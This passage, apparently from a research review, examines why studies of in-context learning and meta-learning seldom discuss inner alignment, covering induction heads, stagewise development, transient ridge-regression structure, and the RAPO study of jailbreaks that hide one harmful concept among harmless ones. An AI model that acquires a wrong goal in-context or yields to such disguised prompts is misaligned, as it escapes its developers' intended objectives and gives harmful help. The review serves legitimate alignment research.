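Four of the same researchers had helped write a review that came closer to the problem (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019). *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* explains how a network trained on many tasks comes to behave as if it were doing Bayesian statistics. Its main demonstration is a coin predictor with 20 memory cells, trained on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. When the researchers plotted the predictor's memory, the states formed a grid much like a table of heads and tails.

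They then discuss learning procedures that arise without anyone intending them. Suppose a network with limited memory reads one endless stream of data from a single source. It has only so many memory states, so it must return to at least one of them repeatedly. If it returns at steps 2, 4, 7 and 10, those returns divide the stream into stretches of two, three and three items. Each stretch starts from the same memory state but at a different point in the source's cycle, so it acts as a new task for the network. Training on enough of the stream therefore has the same effect as training on many separate tasks, and the network can become a learner even though its developers supplied only one task.

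Ortega and colleagues call this spontaneous meta-learning and say one drawback is that "we cannot easily control what will be meta-learned". They add that it could have undesirable results, which they describe as an open problem in AI safety.

That is close to the 2019 argument, since a learning procedure appears without anyone asking for it and its developers don't choose what it learns. It lacks a search guided by an objective that might be wrong. They couldn't have used the term "mesa-optimization", because their first version is dated 8 May 2019 and Hubinger and colleagues published their paper in June. The vocabulary explanation fits this case better than any other. The case also confirms that the older terms of meta-learning could express much of the worry.

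The warning takes up one sentence in a technical report of about a dozen pages. It refers readers to a 2018 blog post on building safe AI, which Pedro Ortega, the report's lead author, wrote with Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team. Ortega had therefore already discussed safety at length, but for a different readership. As far as the report shows, no conference required the warning to be so brief, so researchers seem to keep technical and safety writing separate even without page limits and reviewers.

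### Anthropic's study of induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) do use the alignment terms in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and state that the ultimate aim of their research is to become confident that neural networks are safe. They looked for the mechanism behind in-context learning in 34 language models with up to 13 billion weights.

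Their candidate is the induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before.

The researchers measured in-context learning by subtracting a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text from its average loss on the 500th. In every model with more than one layer, this measure improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. Standard one-layer models can't form induction heads and showed no abrupt improvement. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models improved abruptly too. Disabling induction heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For the largest models,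 the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is mainly correlational, and the researchers rate its strength as medium.

Olsson and colleagues declare an interest in safety, but they reduce inner alignment to the claim that a network may learn while it runs. Where they define in-context learning, they cite Hubinger and colleagues and write that mesa-optimization and inner alignment "postulate that meaningful learning or optimization could occur at test time". This definition includes an inner optimizer but leaves out the possibility that it has the wrong objective. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the same partial definition a year later.

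They come closer to discussing inner alignment in a section on safety, where they point out that a model's behaviour can change during use and that the result could be "a surprising and unwanted off-distribution generalization". They also report there that they saw no evidence of mesa-optimizers.

Induction heads are weak evidence against mesa-optimizers. An induction head searches the prompt for a matching token, but it doesn't rank possible outputs by an objective, so it isn't an optimizer under the 2019 definition. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents six lines of argument, none of which tested whether another part of a network was an optimizer. Copying can also be a step towards optimization, as in the two-layer regression network of von Oswald and colleagues.

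The study differs from the others in two ways, either of which could explain why the alignment terms appear in it. Its larger models learned from ordinary text and can do far more than predict coins. Anthropic also first published it as a long web article, with comments from invited researchers instead of conference reviews. One paper isn't enough to tell which difference explains the terms.

### Regression networks that change their method

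Timaeus, a research organization that hopes to make AI safer by studying how networks develop during training, used the standard regression task for this purpose. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million weights and a regression transformer with about 50,000. They tracked the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely training has to set the weights to keep the loss low.

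For a network with a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the range of weights with a loss below 0.01 is 0.2 wide, and the range with a loss below 0.0001 is 0.02 wide. If the loss is $w^4$, the widths are about 0.63 and 0.2. The width shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss and $\lambda$ is the coefficient, which is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$. A lower coefficient means there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss much, so the network is in effect simpler.

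The researchers divided training into stages at the points where this coefficient levelled off. In its first 1,000 steps, the regression network learned to answer roughly zero to every prompt, which is the best rule that ignores the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to use the examples. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 it kept improving on typical prompts but got worse at learning from prompts with unusually large inputs.

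This result should interest safety researchers because the score on ordinary prompts rose while the network became less reliable elsewhere. A badly chosen step size could have the same effect, so the result doesn't show that the network has a wrong objective. Hoogland and colleagues describe it as a loss of robustness. They thank Evan Hubinger for helpful conversations, but their main text doesn't cite the 2019 paper or mention mesa-optimization. They justify the work as a priority for the science of deep learning.

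In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment of Raventós and colleagues with two-layer transformers of 2.65 million weights and finite sets of up to 32,768 training functions. Networks trained on 128 functions or fewer behaved like the method specialized to the training set, while those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression.

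Between 16 and 128 functions, the networks did both in turn. They first approached ridge regression and became better at new functions, then moved to the specialized method and became worse again. In the earlier example with training slopes of 1 and 4, a network that changed methods would go from nearly the right answer to about half of it late in training. (With only two training functions, a real network would go straight to the specialized method.)

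Carroll and colleagues explain the switch with a result from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ samples, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where $\ell$ is its loss and $\lambda$ its local learning coefficient. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that ridge regression has a loss 0.01 higher than the specialized method and a coefficient 10 lower. After 1,000 samples, its extra loss costs 10 and its simplicity saves 69, so it wins. After 100,000 samples, the loss costs 1,000 and the simplicity saves only 115. The balance tips at about 9,100 samples. Networks don't train by Bayesian inference, so this is an analogy, but the measured losses and coefficients mostly moved in the direction it requires. The analogy also predicts that ridge regression should eventually lose for any finite set of functions, which didn't happen with the larger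 sets, and Carroll and colleagues leave that unexplained.

In 2019 terms, the final network isn't a good example of a proxy objective. It learned what training rewarded, but the training tasks didn't represent the new functions anyone might care about. It is therefore reasonable that the main text doesn't mention "mesa-optimization". Still, the experiment is directly relevant to safety testing, because a developer who checked the network midway through training would have approved a method that further training then replaced.

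Carroll and colleagues connect their work to safety in their impact statement, where they write that a network's internal structure determines how it behaves outside its training data, and through that its "safety, robustness, and alignment properties". The statement makes their motivation clear, but they keep it separate from the analysis. Theorists do read the study. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), which argues that transformers may classify examples by a form of gradient descent, cites it.

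### Alignment papers that draw on the theory

Alignment researchers could also have made the connection, by asking what results about in-context learning imply for inner alignment. They do treat in-context learning as relevant. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, and devotes a section to in-context learning. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) covers it under interpretability and explains circuits and induction heads. Both present in-context learning as something safety researchers need to understand, which is a weaker connection than using a theorem or an experiment about it in an argument about objectives.

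In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) rely on mesa-optimization for their central claim that training can't guarantee the goals of AI agents, so society should govern groups of agents with rules, monitoring and sanctions. Besides the 2019 argument from varied tasks, they give two reasons to expect mesa-optimizers: a search procedure is more compact than a long list of responses, and it helps with tasks that need planning.

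Pierucci and colleagues then summarize research on in-context learning in a single sentence with four citations, as work on whether transformers learn during the forward pass. They use none of its results in their argument. Their evidence of wrong goals comes from the experiments on goal misgeneralization, including CoinRun and Gopher's needless questions. This is a fair choice, since those experiments show wrong goals more clearly than linear regression does. But Pierucci and colleagues also write of proxy goals "acquired in-context", and the regression networks with false pairs or the bird classifier would have been much more direct evidence for that claim.

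In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the theory of in-context learning itself to study how reasoning models respond to jailbreaks. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and jailbreaks are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. *RAPO* treats the written thinking as a context from which the model learns whether to refuse and, following earlier theory, models that learning as gradient descent.

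In their setup, a prompt is the average of one harmful concept and $k$ harmless ones that disguise it. Each time the model writes that the harmful concept is dangerous, it adds an example to its own context. They prove that the number of these judgements needed for the model to refuse grows at least in proportion to $k$.

A simplified attention layer shows why. If a prompt contains one harmful concept and $k$ harmless ones, all perpendicular vectors of length 1, the harmful concept's similarity to the whole prompt is $1/(k+1)$. Each judgement adds 0.25 times this similarity to a refusal score, and the model refuses when the score reaches 0.5. With one harmless concept, each judgement adds 0.125, so the model refuses after four. With seven, each adds about 0.031, so it needs 16.

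They also measured how much of a small reasoning model's thinking was about safety. The table gives their results for the model, Qwen-3-1.7B, on harmful prompts at three levels of complexity.

| Complexity | Successful attacks (%) | Safety share of thinking when the model refused (%) | Safety share when the attack succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 9 | 55.1 | 27.2 |
| Level 2 | 36 | 41.9 | 18.7 |
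| Level 3 | 58 | 24.8 | 6.4 |

The pattern fits the theorem but may have a simpler explanation, since a model that is already going to refuse will write more about danger and less about the task. Wei and colleagues then trained models to match their safety reasoning to the complexity of the prompt. For one model, this cut the success rate of attacks on a standard test from 68.7% to 5.6%. The training also directly rewarded refusals of harmful requests, so the improvement alone doesn't confirm the theory behind it. There is also no good evidence that large language models learn from prompts by gradient descent.

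They borrowed the theorists' habit of taking the objective as given. They assume a correct rule for recognizing harmful concepts and attribute failures to "inadequate optimization", which in the terms used earlier means a weak optimizer. In their formal model, a judgement has the value 1 if it is a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a language model that wrongly concludes that a request is safe gets the same value as one that never considers whether it is. An inner alignment problem would show up in that wrong conclusion. Although this is alignment research with in-context learning theory at its core, it still covers only how much optimization takes place and leaves out what the optimization is for.

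### The four explanations and these cases

All these studies assume a fixed objective. Mikulik and colleagues measured distance from a Bayes-optimal agent, Olsson and colleagues measured a fall in loss, and Carroll and colleagues compared their networks with two known methods. The view that researchers ask about capability therefore fits every case, but this is weak evidence for it. Nearly any technical paper has a measure of success, so this explanation would have been hard to refute with any selection of papers. The other three explanations were easier to refute, and each failed to fit at least one case.

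The sample is also small and far from random, and several authors appear in more than one study.

| Explanation | What it predicts for authors with safety motives | What the cases show |
|---|---|---|
| Toy tasks leave no room for a proxy goal | They omit inner alignment when they study toy tasks and raise it when they study richer models | Mostly correct. Olsson and colleagues raise it for language models, and Mikulik and colleagues omit it for coins and bandits. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a language model, though a very small one, and leave it out of their main text |
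| The field asks about capability and takes the objective as given | They set a measure of success in advance and study how well a network meets it | Correct in every case, including the alignment paper by Wei and colleagues. Almost any technical paper would fit |
| The two communities use different words | Authors who know the alignment terms use them | Wrong for Mikulik and colleagues, who included an author of the 2019 paper. Right for Olsson and colleagues, although they define inner alignment without the wrong objective. Ortega and colleagues wrote before the term existed and described much of the problem without it |
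| Conference norms discourage the framing | They omit it from conference papers and discuss it elsewhere | Mixed. Olsson and colleagues used the terms in a web article, and Mikulik and colleagues avoided them at NeurIPS. But Ortega and colleagues gave the worry only one sentence in a technical report |
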